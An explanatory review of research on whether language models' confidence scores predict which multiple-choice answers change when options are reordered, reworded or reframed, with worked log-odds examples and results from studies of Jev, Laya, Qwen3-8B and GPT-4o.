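# Does a language model's confidence predict which answers survive reordering, rewording and reframing?

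## What counts as confidence and what counts as a stable answer

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. People use such models to answer exam questions, grade other models' work, stand in for survey respondents and make small decisions inside software. In many of these uses, the model picks one option from a list. The wording of the question and the order of the options often affect its answer, though neither should.

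Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, asked the model Jev to choose between two equally costly programs. One eliminated a single risk, and the other prevented more harm overall. They listed the programs in both orders and collected 250 responses for each. Jev chose the program that prevented more harm in 99.6% of responses when it was listed second, and in 65.6% when it was listed first. The facts were the same in both cases, so the order of the options decided the outcome in roughly a third of responses.

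In the first order alone, the answers were almost unanimous, but the confidence value that Jev returned with them averaged only 34%, where 100% means certainty. If a model's confidence shows which answers will change after reordering, rewording or reframing, software can act on the confident answers and send the rest to a person. Otherwise, some of the answers that pass the check will still depend on how someone happened to lay out the question.

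A *presentation change* is a change in order, wording or framing that should leave the right answer the same. A *flip* is a change in the content of the chosen answer after a presentation change.

### Confidence signals

*Stated confidence* is a number or phrase the model writes when asked how sure it is of its answer. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, asked models to compare two responses and give brief reasoning, then their confidence as an integer from 0 to 100, then a verdict on which response was better. They think that having the model write the number before the verdict may weaken the signal. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked instead for a probability of "yes" and a probability of "no". They also cite a benchmark whose developers noticed that written probabilities tend to cluster on round values, so thresholds of 82 and 84 may well keep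 the same answers.

*Token-probability confidence* can be measured without asking the model an extra question. Before a model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the relevant tokens are the option letters. Suppose the letters A to D get 0.54, 0.27, 0.06 and 0.03. These sum to 0.90 because the remaining 0.10 went to other tokens. Dividing each by 0.90 gives 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03, so the token-probability confidence in answer A is 0.60. Studies differ in how they calculate this confidence. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) averaged the top token's probability over twelve wordings of each question, so its figure describes the question as a whole, and someone who asks only once can't calculate it.

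A probability that comes from a list of lettered options can depend on the order of the list. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) avoid this by showing the model one option at a time and reading off the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They divide "yes" by "no" to get the odds for each option, then scale the odds to sum to one. If three options get "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 (and "no" takes the remainder), the odds are 9, 1 and 0.11, and the scaled values are 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. The largest scaled value is the *order-free confidence*. However, the model judges each option without seeing the alternatives, which Huang and colleagues found leads to some wrong answers.

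*Agreement across repeated samples* is how often a model reaches the same conclusion when the same prompt is run several times. HackerNoon's *Measuring LLM Reliability With Semantic Entropy in Production Systems* describes a moderation system that labelled one post safe, borderline and a policy violation on three runs. A common summary is the entropy of the answers, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of runs that reached each conclusion. It is 0 when five runs agree, 0.72 when one of the five dissents and 2.32 when all five differ. The measure only works if the model samples its words with some randomness. Under greedy decoding, where the model always writes the most probable token, repeated runs should agree whether or not the model understands the question. Even with randomness, every run presents the question in the same way, so five runs can all agree on one answer and five more can all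 agree on a different one when the order changes.

*Typed decision models*, also called System One models, return a choice among given options with probabilities instead of text. The start-up TypeSafe AI released the first of them, Jev, in mid-September 2026, and AI Central's *The Decision Engine* counted six more companies with similar products within three weeks. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, a multiple-choice question to Jev returns the chosen option, a probability for every option and a confidence value. Imperatrice and colleagues give the formula for that last field. For n options, of which the most probable has probability p_max:

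confidence = (n × p_max − 1) / (n − 1)

Confidence is 0 when the probability is split evenly and 1 when one option has all of it. With three options at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the confidence is (3 × 0.6 − 1) / 2 = 0.4. In the question about the two programs, Jev gave the protective program a mean probability of 66.8% in the first order, so the confidence is 2 × 0.668 − 1 = 0.336, or the 34% above.

The confidence field is therefore calculated from probabilities. Jev never writes anything about how sure it is, so the field is closely related to token-probability confidence, although its name suggests stated confidence. The formula uses only the top probability, so 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives the same 0.4 as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, even though the runner-up is further behind in the first case. The value also depends on the number of options. If a model splits its probability evenly between two options out of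 ten, the formula gives (10 × 0.5 − 1) / 9 = 0.44, which is higher than the 0.4 for the clear favourite among three. A threshold tuned on three-option questions will not carry over to ten-option ones.

Different signals from the same model can disagree, so a finding about one of them does not automatically hold for the others.

### Calibration

Most evaluations of confidence measure *calibration*, or whether confidence matches accuracy. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* describes TypeSafe's training goal as having answers with an 80% probability be correct about 80% of the time. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, since a single answer is either correct or not.

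A model's confidence can be well calibrated without predicting which answers are stable. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with 80% confidence, and gets 80 right. If reordering the options makes 20 of the right answers wrong and 20 of the wrong answers right, and confidence stays at 80% on every question, the model is perfectly calibrated in both orders. But 40 answers changed, and they had the same confidence as the 60 that didn't.

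A confident answer can also be stable but wrong. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev whether it was more probable that a person held a certain occupation, or that the person held that occupation and belonged to an activist group. The second statement can never be more probable than the first, but Jev chose it in all 500 responses to their edited version of this problem, with a mean confidence of 94% in one order of the options and 95% in the other. One question cannot settle whether a model is calibrated, but here Jev's high confidence correctly predicted that its answer would survive reversing the options, even though the answer was wrong.

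Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, claims both that the product's higher confidence means higher accuracy and that it gives similar answers to similar inputs. Evidence for the first claim does not support the second. Li and colleagues similarly point out that good calibration on one wording of a question does not show that a model's probabilities agree across wordings.

### Order, wording and framing

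*Option order* is the cleanest presentation change because the words stay exactly the same. But four options have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so researchers test only a few. Huang and colleagues compare the original order with one shuffle. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) rotates the list so that every option appears in every position once, and *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) gets the same balance from a random Latin square (a grid in which every option appears once in each row and once in each column). Testing more orders can reveal more flips but can't undo those already found, so flip rates from studies that tried different numbers of orders are not directly comparable. Nearly all of these rates understate how many answers would change under at least one order.

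*Question order* matters when a model answers several questions in one conversation, as in a survey, because the model reads the earlier questions and answers before it answers the next one. Typed decision models should be unaffected by question order by design. TypeSafe AI, for example, states that Jev evaluates every question in a request in isolation.

Changes of *wording* include paraphrases, different prompt templates and small spelling errors. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, call two prompts intent-aligned if they differ in these ways but serve the same goal. Whether they serve the same goal is a matter of judgement, unlike with changes of option order. Zhuo and colleagues had language models rewrite prompts from two benchmarks, and annotators judged that between 88% and 92% of the sampled rewrites had the same meaning as the originals. So a few of the "flips"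 in a rewording study may be reasonable responses to a slightly different question.

*Framing* presents the same facts in different terms, for example as gains or as losses. If 600 people are in danger, "200 will live" and "400 will die" describe the same result. A *framing effect* is a change in response between two such descriptions. Unlike ordinary rewording, a change of framing tends to shift responses in a known direction, at least for human readers.

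### Stable and flipping items

Zhuo and colleagues reproduce a school science question in which oak trees in a park produce more acorns than usual, and the next year there are more chipmunks. The possible explanations are more shade, more food, more oxygen and more water. The table shows how three imaginary models might answer under the four rotations of this list.

| Order of options A to D | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
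|---|---|---|---|
| shade, food, oxygen, water | B (food) | D (water) | A (shade) |
| water, shade, food, oxygen | C (food) | A (water) | A (water) |
| oxygen, water, shade, food | D (food) | B (water) | A (oxygen) |
| food, oxygen, water, shade | A (food) | C (water) | A (food) |
| Class | stable-correct | stable-wrong | flipping |

Model 3 picks the same letter each time, even though the answer behind that letter changes. Ok and colleagues therefore count flips by content rather than by letter. Counting letters would make Model 3 look perfectly steady and Model 1 erratic. The *flip rate* is the share of items (questions) whose chosen content changes between any of the orders tested. An item whose answer never changes is *stable-correct* if that answer is right and *stable-wrong* if it isn't.

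Researchers can measure the flip rate without an answer key, so they can also use it on survey questions, which have no right answer. When questions do have right answers, accuracy limits the flip rate. An item that flips has at least one wrong answer among its K rotations, so Ok and colleagues derive that the flip rate cannot exceed K × (1 − accuracy), with accuracy averaged over the rotations. A model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them, so very accurate models are steady partly because of this limit.

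For changes of wording, Zhuo and colleagues use a different measure, *PromptSensiScore*, which they went on to compare with the model's confidence. It is the mean difference in correctness over all pairs of prompts. Let Y be 1 when the model is right under a prompt and 0 when it is wrong. For one question and m prompts:

S = Σ |Y(i) − Y(j)| / (m(m − 1)/2)

The sum runs over all pairs of prompts, and a dataset's score is the average of S over its questions. Twelve prompts form 66 pairs. If the model is wrong under one prompt, that prompt disagrees with the other eleven, and S = 11/66 = 0.17. With three wrong answers, 3 × 9 = 27 pairs disagree, and S = 27/66 = 0.41. S reaches its maximum of 36/66 = 0.55 when six answers are right and six are wrong.

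PromptSensiScore misses a switch from one wrong answer to another, because both count as 0 and the difference between them is 0. A model that switches among three wrong answers across all twelve prompts gets the same score as a model that is right every time. Chatterjee and colleagues raise this objection to accuracy-based measures in general. Their own index compares a response's probability under two prompts, so it detects a switch between wrong answers, and also a shift in probability that doesn't change the answer.

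### Scoring a predictor of flips

The usual measure of how well low confidence separates flipping items from stable ones is *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the probability that a random flipping item has lower confidence than a random stable one, with ties counting half. Suppose two flipping items have confidence 0.5 and 0.8, and three stable items have 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95. The flipping item has lower confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

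Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If only 10% of items flip, calling every answer stable is right 90% of the time but identifies none of the flips, and its AUROC is 0.5. But AUROC depends only on how items are ranked. A model whose stated confidence is always between 90 and 99 could score a perfect 1.0 if every item that flips has lower confidence than every item that doesn't. Such a model might be badly overconfident, but its confidence would still predict its flips very well once someone found the right threshold.

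These measures mean little without a control that repeats the identical prompt, because some models give different answers to the same input. If 15% of answers change after a shuffle and 12% change when the same prompt is repeated, the order accounts for very little. Li and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities shift slightly between identical requests, so they asked every question twice and estimated how much inconsistency this noise alone would produce. The inconsistency they measured between related questions was about five times as large. Shaik and colleagues, using greedy decoding, repeated 100 comparisons in the same order and saw no verdict change for any of their four models. Swapping the two responses changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the model.

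Tests that insert a remark into the prompt need a further control, because any added text might change the answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) therefore reports the odds that an answer flips after a remark relative to the odds that it flips after a neutral note.

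## Why confidence should predict stability, and when it cannot

When a model is nearly undecided between two options, a small change to the prompt can change its answer. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, conjectured that order changes an answer when the model is unsure which of its top choices is right and also favours some positions in the list. If so, confidence should predict these changes, because it measures how unsure the model is. But favouring a position also changes the confidence.

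### A two-option illustration

The illustrative model below is simple enough to work by hand. It uses *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of one option's probability to the other's. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, 2 to 88% and 4 to 98.2%, while negative values favour the other option. Log-odds of x convert back to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Suppose a question has two options, X and Y. Let d be the log-odds in favour of X based on content alone, and let b be the amount added to an option's log-odds when it is listed first. For now, assume that b is positive and the same for every question, and that the software always takes the more probable option.

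log-odds of X when X comes first = d + b

log-odds of X when X comes second = d − b

The answer flips when one of these is positive and the other negative, which happens exactly when |d| is smaller than b.

If d = 0.5 and b = 2, the log-odds are 2.5 with X first, and X gets 92%. With X second, they are −1.5, so X gets 18% and Y gets 82%. Each answer looks fairly confident alone, but the two contradict each other. The order-free confidence, which depends only on d, is 62%.

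Both d and b can be recovered from the log-odds in the two orders: d is half their sum, (2.5 − 1.5)/2 = 0.5, and b is half their difference, (2.5 + 1.5)/2 = 2. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to language models that compare two responses on a five-point scale. It warns that the results can be distorted near the ends of the scale, where a verdict cannot move any further. *DIAL* (2026) traces the idea of a separate term for order to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977.

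A bonus of 2, which gives the first of two equally good options a probability of 88%, is large but realistic. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, use the example of a judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time, which corresponds to b = 2.2. They also found a real judge that picked the first response in more than 99% of its verdicts when it saw the same pairs in both orders. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, estimated b for fifteen judges at between −2.4 and 1.7, with three within 0.1 of zero. A negative value means the model favours the second position. All three judges in *BayesJudge* (2026) favoured the second position, with estimates from about −0.1 to −2.35. So both the size and the direction of the bonus have to be measured for each model.

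Typed decision models can have a similar position bonus. *Maya a1* (Khan and Logesh L, 2026) quotes a note in the code of one such model, Laya, reporting that the scores for five identical options spanned a range of 3.59. Because the options were identical, the whole spread comes from position. For a question of this size, Laya divides the scores by 1.76 before turning them into probabilities, which leaves a difference of about 2.0 between the best and worst positions.

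### What a single order can reveal

Most software asks a model each question once, so the user sees only one set of log-odds and has to guess whether the answer would stay the same if the options were swapped. Whether it would depends on the position of the chosen option.

Suppose the chosen option was in the favoured position, with log-odds m. Swapping the options moves the bonus to its rival, which lowers the log-odds to m − 2b, so the answer survives only if m is greater than 2b. When b = 2, the threshold is 4, or 98.2%, and the 92% answer above is well below that. If the chosen option was in the other position, the swap raises its log-odds to m + 2b, so the answer always survives, even if the model gave it only 51%.

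| Bonus b | Probability of the favoured option when both are equally good | Probability above which an answer in the favoured position is stable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% |

Probabilities are an awkward scale for this because they bunch up near 100%. Answers at 98% and 99.9% look alike, but their log-odds are 3.9 and 6.9, and with b = 2 only the second is stable. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *AnyJev Technical Report* while building a system that reads typed decisions from ordinary language models and averages them over every rotation of the options. They wanted the system to stop early when further rotations were unlikely to change its answer, with at most 1% disagreement. A stopping rule based on the gap between the top two log-probabilities met that target on all four combinations of model and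 task, though they tested it on the same data they used to set it. A rule based on the gap between the top two probabilities met the target on only two.

The threshold applies in only one position, so a flipping answer and a stable one can have the same confidence, which limits the AUROC. Suppose that d is spread evenly between −6 and 6 across many questions, b = 2 and X always comes first. The questions with d between −2 and 2 flip, so order-free confidence separates them perfectly from the rest and its AUROC is 1.

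Token-probability confidence from the single order does worse. The flipping answers have log-odds between 0 and 4. Half of the stable answers choose X with log-odds between 4 and 8, so they correctly rank as safer. The other half choose Y with log-odds in the same range as the flipping answers, so confidence separates these two groups no better than chance, and the overall AUROC is 0.75. A predictor that also used the chosen option's position would bring the AUROC back to 1.

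A question that Ok and colleagues tested shows how misleading a single option order can be. They asked the small model Phi-3-mini which type of energy a radiator gives off, with heat as option A, followed by light, solar and electrical. The model chose A in that order and in the other three rotations, where A was wrong. In those three rotations it gave the wrong answer a probability of 56%, 56% and 68%, and gave heat almost all of the rest, so its low confidence would have been a reason to doubt those answers.

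The original order is more worrying, because the model may have been correct and extremely confident in an answer that changes under every other rotation. In the other three rotations, each wrong option got more than half the probability when it was A and at most about 1% when it was not. If heat gets a similar boost from being A, and the other three letters are roughly equal, then heat must have had more than 99% in the original order.

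### The shift must be small compared with the margin

The two-option result is a special case of a more general one. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), which studies text classifiers whose output varies with computing conditions, proves that a label cannot change if its lead over the runner-up is more than twice the largest shift in any option's score. The scores are logits, the raw values that a model converts into probabilities, and differences between them are log-odds. A shift that raises every option equally has no effect. An answer with a smaller lead may still survive, for example because the shift helps it.

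Predicting stability from the margin requires knowing how large the shift is, which depends on the kind of presentation change. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared four models on six datasets and found that changing the option order disturbed answers more than any other kind of change. An answer with a large enough margin to survive rewording may therefore still change when the options are reordered.

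The shift also varies from question to question. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took questions that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly and tried to predict which rewrites would make it answer wrongly. The margin under the original wording predicted this with an AUROC of 0.869. A predictor that also used how far each rewrite moved the model's internal state, and how much a later part of the network enlarged that movement, reached 0.953. Most of the predictive power comes from the margin, but the size of the shift adds information that no confidence value from the original wording can contain.

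In another experiment, Hu and colleagues tested the same rewrites under four option orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused an error, 28 did so in only one order, and none did so in all four. The effect of a rewrite therefore depends on the option order, so it can't be measured once and then subtracted.

Position does not add a fixed amount to an option's score either. If it did, option i in position j would score c(i) + b(j), where c(i) depends on content and b(j) on position, when there are more than two options. Zhang and colleagues point out that averaging log-probabilities over all rotations would then cancel the position effect exactly, since every option takes every position once. But on two 20-option tasks, reversing the list still changed 14% and 18% of answers after averaging, down from 33% on both before averaging.

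Huang and colleagues found a more direct problem with the additive model. They kept a question's three leading options in place and shuffled only the other seventeen, to which the language model gave almost no probability when it scored each option alone. If position only added a bonus, the order of those seventeen could not affect the choice among the leading three. But the shuffle changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, about as many as shuffling only the leading three (14.0%). The additive model with fixed b is therefore a reasonable guide to which answers are at risk, but it can't guarantee that any particular answer will survive reordering.

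### The shift must not inflate the confidence

In the worked example, the bonus that flips the answer also raises its confidence from 62% to 92%. Order-free confidence avoids this, and so does averaging the log-odds from both orders, which gives 0.5, or 62%. Averaging the probabilities gives (92% + 18%)/2 = 55%, which picks the right winner but understates its lead. Liu and colleagues derive that, for nearly equal options, averaging probabilities multiplies the log-odds by 1 − D², where D is the judge's probability of picking the first of two equal responses minus its probability of picking the second. With a bonus of b = 2, D is 0.76 and the factor is 0.42.

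General overconfidence is a separate and less serious problem here. A common way to recalibrate a model is to divide all its log-odds by a constant, called a temperature, which shrinks d and b by the same factor. With a temperature of 2, the 92% and 82% in the example become 78% and 68%, which are lower but still contradictory. The threshold for a stable answer also falls, from 98.2% to 88%. This recalibration doesn't change which answers flip or, in a two-option question, how confidence ranks them.

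Wording and framing are harder to control for than order. Researchers can score an option without putting it in a list, but they have to choose some words to describe an outcome. They can therefore compare confidence under a gain or loss frame only with an average over the descriptions they thought to try, not with a frame-free confidence.

It is also unclear which quantity a model's stated confidence reflects. If it reflects d, it could be more useful than the token probabilities from one order. If it reflects d + b, it is inflated in the same way as those probabilities. If the model writes 95 for nearly every answer, its stated confidence predicts very little. The two-option model can't show which of these is true, so it has to be tested.

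### The shift must differ between the presentations

A flip can reveal only what changes between presentations. A *systematic bias* is a lean towards one kind of answer, such as longer answers, that persists however the question is presented. With such a bias, d is the sum of q, the log-odds that the evidence supports, and s, a lean that stays with the option wherever it appears. The log-odds in the two orders become q + s + b and q + s − b.

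Suppose that Y is better, with q = −1, and b is still 2. Without a lean, X has log-odds of 1 when it comes first and −3 when it comes second, so the answer flips and a reordering test reveals the problem. With a lean of s = 4 towards X, the log-odds become 5 and 1, and the model chooses X in both orders, with probabilities of 99.3% and 73%. The lean has turned an item that flips into a stable-wrong one and raised order-free confidence from 73% to 95%.

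Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons between fixed items cannot separate q from s, because adding an amount to one and subtracting it from the other leaves every probability the same. In their experiments, even 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the split. Changing the feature that the lean attaches to does help. When they wrote the same content in a short and an elaborated version and had judges compare the two, q cancelled out and they could measure the preference for elaboration.

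Repeating a question under one frame cannot reveal that frame's effect either. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found much more disagreement between gain and loss frames than between repeated runs of one frame.

Even without a bias of this kind, a model can give a stable wrong answer because it is mistaken about the content. Making answers more stable can then increase the number of stable errors. When Ok and colleagues combined each order with its reverse, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of items with stable but wrong answers rose by 6.2 points. Not every flip is a serious failure, either. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that flips between responses of nearly equal quality are expected noise, whereas a flip between clearly unequal ones is strong evidence that the judge made a mistake.

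### Predictions

The two-option model makes several predictions that experiments can test:

- Flips should become rarer as order-free confidence rises. If the flip rate stayed flat, the explanation in terms of margins would be wrong.
- Token-probability confidence from a single order should predict flips less well than order-free confidence, especially in models with a strong position bias. Confident answers that flip should mostly be ones where the chosen option was in the favoured position.
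- A threshold that works for one model, or for rewording, should let through more flips where the typical shift is larger.
- Framing should move the probabilities of confident answers too, even when the answers stay the same. With d = 6 and a shift of 2 in either direction, the model gives X 99.97% under one frame and 98.2% under the other, so a study that only counts flips would find no effect.
- Raising the confidence threshold should remove answers that depend on presentation before it removes answers produced by a strong systematic bias. The biased answers may even make up a growing share of those that remain.

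## Experiments on questions with a correct answer

With an answer key, researchers can check whether confident answers survive a change in presentation and whether the surviving answers are right. Zhuo and colleagues ran an early test in 2024 on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge with five options per question. They used three small models that anyone can download (Mistral-7B-Instruct, InternLM2-7B-Chat and InternLM2-20B-Chat) and put every question into twelve templates. Three templates were plain questions, three gave the model a role, three made an emotional appeal and three specified the form of the answer.

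They then grouped the questions by PromptSensiScore and averaged the token-probability confidence in each group. In all three models, confidence was highest on the questions that the model answered most consistently. They show this in a bar chart and give no AUROC, so it is unclear how strongly confidence predicts consistency.

The confidence in that chart is the model's top probability averaged over all twelve templates, regardless of which option received it. The average includes templates that someone using a single prompt would never see, including any in which two options came close, so it probably tracks instability better than the confidence from one prompt would. But it can still be high when the model's answers contradict each other. If a model gives X 92% in one template and Y 82% in another, the average is 87%.

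The stability score, PromptSensiScore, may make the relationship between confidence and stability look weaker than it is. It counts a question as stable even if the model switches between answers, as long as they are all wrong. Confidence on such questions is probably low, which would pull down the stable group's average confidence.

### Scoring options in a list and one at a time

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues compared token-probability confidence with order-free confidence on the same questions. One task was to sort messages from bank customers into twenty intents. To measure token-probability confidence, they listed all twenty intents under the letters A to T and read the probability of each letter. To measure order-free confidence, they used twenty prompts, each asking whether one intent was correct, and compared the odds of "yes". For example, if a customer wrote that the bank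 had used the wrong exchange rate for a purchase abroad, one prompt would ask whether "card payment wrong exchange rate" was the correct intent.

This analysis uses order-free confidence only to measure how sure the model is. Huang and colleagues still counted flips in the answers the model chose from the list, and the option it chooses from the list is not always the one it scores highest when it scores each option alone.

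The small open model Qwen3-8B answered 600 questions with 20 options each. Half were bank messages and half were newsgroup posts to sort by topic. Each question appeared with its options in their original order and in one shuffled order. The shuffle changed more than a third of the answers with order-free confidence below 0.8, 30% of those between 0.8 and 0.9, about 17% of those between 0.9 and 0.999, and 7% of those with the highest confidence.

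Over the same range, the average token-probability confidence rose only from 93% to 99.5%. So a user who saw only the list would see about 93% confidence on a group of questions where more than a third of the answers depended on the order.

The probability from the list could still be useful. The gap between 93% and 99.5% is larger on the log-odds scale (2.6 and 5.3) than it looks, and a high enough threshold might exclude many of the answers that flip. Huang and colleagues grouped the questions only by order-free confidence, so their figures can't show how well the list's own probability would rank them. The figures do show that even a 90% threshold would let through many answers that depend on the order.

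### How many flips confidence catches

Order-free confidence was below 0.9 on 142 of the 600 questions, and a full shuffle changed 38% of those answers, or about 54. On the other 458 questions, the shuffle changed 11.6%, or about 53. Discarding the quarter of questions with confidence below 0.9 would remove only half of the changed answers. With a further split at 0.999, the published rates give an AUROC of roughly 0.7, which is clearly better than guessing but far below the 1.0 that order-free confidence would reach if position shifted every question's log-odds by the same amount.

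The flips may explain why the separation is imperfect. In more than 90% of them, at least one of the two answers was among the model's three highest-ranked options when it scored each option alone. That fits the idea that order matters when a few leading options have close scores. But in 47% of Qwen3-8B's flips on the bank messages, the model chose a top-three option in one list and an option ranked fourth or lower in the other.

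Answers are less stable when the list of options is longer, partly because the model is less certain of them. When Huang and colleagues increased the number of options from 2 to 20, the flip rate rose from 4.7% to 17.0% on the bank messages and from 5.3% to 18.7% on the newsgroup posts. The share of questions with an order-free confidence below 0.9 also rose, from 7% to 24%, and the share at 0.999 or above fell from 82% to 43%.

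The second model, Gemma 4 12B, was uncertain about slightly more questions than Qwen3-8B (29% against 24%) but changed its answer less often (11% against 18%). Below a confidence of 0.9, a full shuffle changed 20% of Gemma's answers and 38% of Qwen's. Because the same confidence value meant nearly twice the risk of a changed answer in Qwen, a threshold tuned on Gemma would be too lenient for Qwen.

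Khan and Logesh L found a steeper relationship in November 2026 with Laya, a typed decision model that anyone can download. They gave it 951 questions with three, five or twelve options. They tried every rotation of the options for questions with three or five, and six random orders for those with twelve. Laya changed its answer at least once on 25.8% of the questions. They sorted the questions into thirds by Laya's average confidence across all the orders. They then applied the same cut-offs to a version they had trained on 2,818 further examples with shuffled options.

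| Average confidence | Released model: questions | Released model: flip rate | After shuffled training: questions | After shuffled training: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 317 | 53.9% | 19 | 73.7% |
| Middle third | 317 | 15.8% | 171 | 28.7% |
| Highest third | 317 | 7.6% | 761 | 0.7% |

The released model still flipped on 2.6% of questions in the most confident fifth. If questions in the same band are treated as tied in confidence, the table implies an AUROC of about 0.77 for the released model and 0.90 for the retrained one. The 73.7% comes from only 19 questions. The highest band is more informative because, after retraining, it contains 80% of the questions but only 5 of the 68 flips.

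Most of that improvement came from training on the examples, rather than from shuffling their options. Training on the same examples in a fixed order cut the overall flip rate from 25.8% to 11.4%, and shuffling cut it further to 7.2%. Some preference for certain positions also remained. When Khan and Logesh L gave the released model twelve options with identical descriptions, it assigned the most likely position 4.9 times the probability of the least likely. After shuffled training, the ratio was still 2.2. So the retrained model seems to be steadier largely because it is better at the tasks and its margins are wider, and position can still determine its answer when the content gives little basis for choosing.

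The large gap between the thirds calls for caution. Like Zhuo and colleagues' measure, the confidence is an average, which isn't available to a user who runs only one order. The test also mixes questions that Laya can process with questions that it mostly can't. On messages in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi and Tamil, 81 of 109 answers flipped, which is a third of all the flips in the test. Low confidence on those messages may reflect an unfamiliar language, which a simple language check would also detect. The flip rate was 19.7% among the 605 questions in the English-language categories, but the breakdown into thirds combines all languages.

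The 2.6% probably underestimates how many of the most confident answers depend on the order. When Khan and Logesh L used 24 orders instead of 6 on the twelve-option questions, the released model's flip rate rose from 26.7% to 35.2%. They didn't repeat the breakdown by confidence with the extra orders.

The released model was also much less accurate on questions where its answer flipped (41.6%) than on those where it didn't (78.6%). Questions that are hard for the model tend to produce low confidence, wrong answers and flips together, so a confidence score can predict flips without containing any information specific to order.

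### Overconfidence where the model is unsure

The narrow range of token-probability confidence in the Qwen3-8B experiment suggests that presenting a question in one fixed way inflates confidence most on the questions the model is least able to answer. *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (Liu, Wang and He, 2025) tested this directly on two models that accept both images and text, GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B, using 2,000 questions built from two image datasets. Each question showed an image with four descriptions, two of them true, and asked the model to pick a true one.

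They varied six features that shouldn't matter: the phrasing, the order of the descriptions, their labels, and the image's shape, orientation and fine detail. For each feature, they ran ten varied prompts and averaged the probabilities. They treated the average as a less biased reference and measured how much more certain the model looked under a single prompt. They measured certainty by the entropy over three outcomes: either true description, the first false one and the second false one, so splitting probability between the two true descriptions didn't count as uncertainty.

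For GPT-4o, the single prompt exaggerated certainty more when the reference confidence was lower, for all six features on both datasets. The effect was largest for the order of the descriptions. On one dataset, each 10-point drop in reference confidence went with about 0.076 of additional missing entropy, compared with 0.017 for phrasing and 0.014 for image orientation. For Qwen2-VL-72B, the effects were in the same direction in all twelve comparisons, but they were smaller and four were not statistically significant.

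Liu and colleagues also measured how far each feature moved the entropy in either direction. In every comparison, GPT-4o's entropy moved more on questions with low reference confidence. With Qwen2-VL-72B, however, changing the labels had larger effects on questions where the model was more confident, on both datasets. So the claim that bias matters most when a model is unsure fits GPT-4o here, but it doesn't hold for every model.

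Part of the overconfidence result follows from arithmetic. If two presentations give an option 92% and 18%, their average is 55%, and each presentation looks overconfident compared with that average. The more the prompts disagree, the flatter their average becomes. The finding is therefore partly a measure of disagreement between presentations, which Liu and colleagues didn't count as flips. It still matters to users, because someone who sends only the first prompt sees 92%, not the average.

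Their reference confidence is the average probability of the two true descriptions, so it also depends on the answer key. A model that is sure of a false description gets a low value and counts as unsure. This is less worrying because the results were similar when they used the entropy of the averaged answer instead.

On one dataset, varying the prompt also made GPT-4o's confidence better at detecting wrong answers. Its entropy under a single prompt separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.75. Repeating the identical prompt ten times gave 0.74, while ten different orders gave 0.78. Varying the phrasing, order and labels and combining the results gave 0.81, but took thirty calls. The improvement came from the variation, since repetition alone added nothing.

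### Steady accuracy with changing answers

Accuracy can reveal a presentation effect when one version of a question is plainly worse than another. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) gave typed decision models 500 customer support tickets and a rule for scoring their priority. The rule gives zero to two points for urgency, one for an angry customer and one for a gold or enterprise account, for a maximum of four. An angry enterprise customer who wants to change the email address on the account gets one point each for urgency, anger and account type, for a total of three.

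Jev's accuracy ranged from 70.8% to 94.6% depending on how this rule was worded, although every version contained the full rule. Its flip rate across the wordings was 21%. On an easier question, about how urgent a phishing email sounded, Jev was right under every wording and never flipped. Rewording changed Jev's answers when it had to combine several conditions, which is also where it made mistakes.

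Jev's confidence was generally lower for those mistakes than for its correct answers. Under the standard wording, software could keep the 80% of Jev's priority answers with the highest confidence, and at most 5% of them would be wrong. Sharma and colleagues didn't group the flips by confidence, so it is unclear whether the same 80% would have survived rewording.

In another test, they deleted the customer's account type from the tickets, which left two neighbouring priorities equally well supported. A model whose confidence followed the evidence would split its probability between them, but Jev still gave its top choice 89% on average. The Kev models, a family of open typed decision models, gave theirs between 28% and 51%. Jev may assume the same account type every time, which would make its answers stable, but its confidence would then reflect that assumption rather than the ticket.

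Accuracy is a poor guide to stability when a model switches between wrong answers and other answers. A version of Laya scored within a fairly narrow range, 34.7% to 41.2%, across the priority wordings, but its flip rate was 29%.

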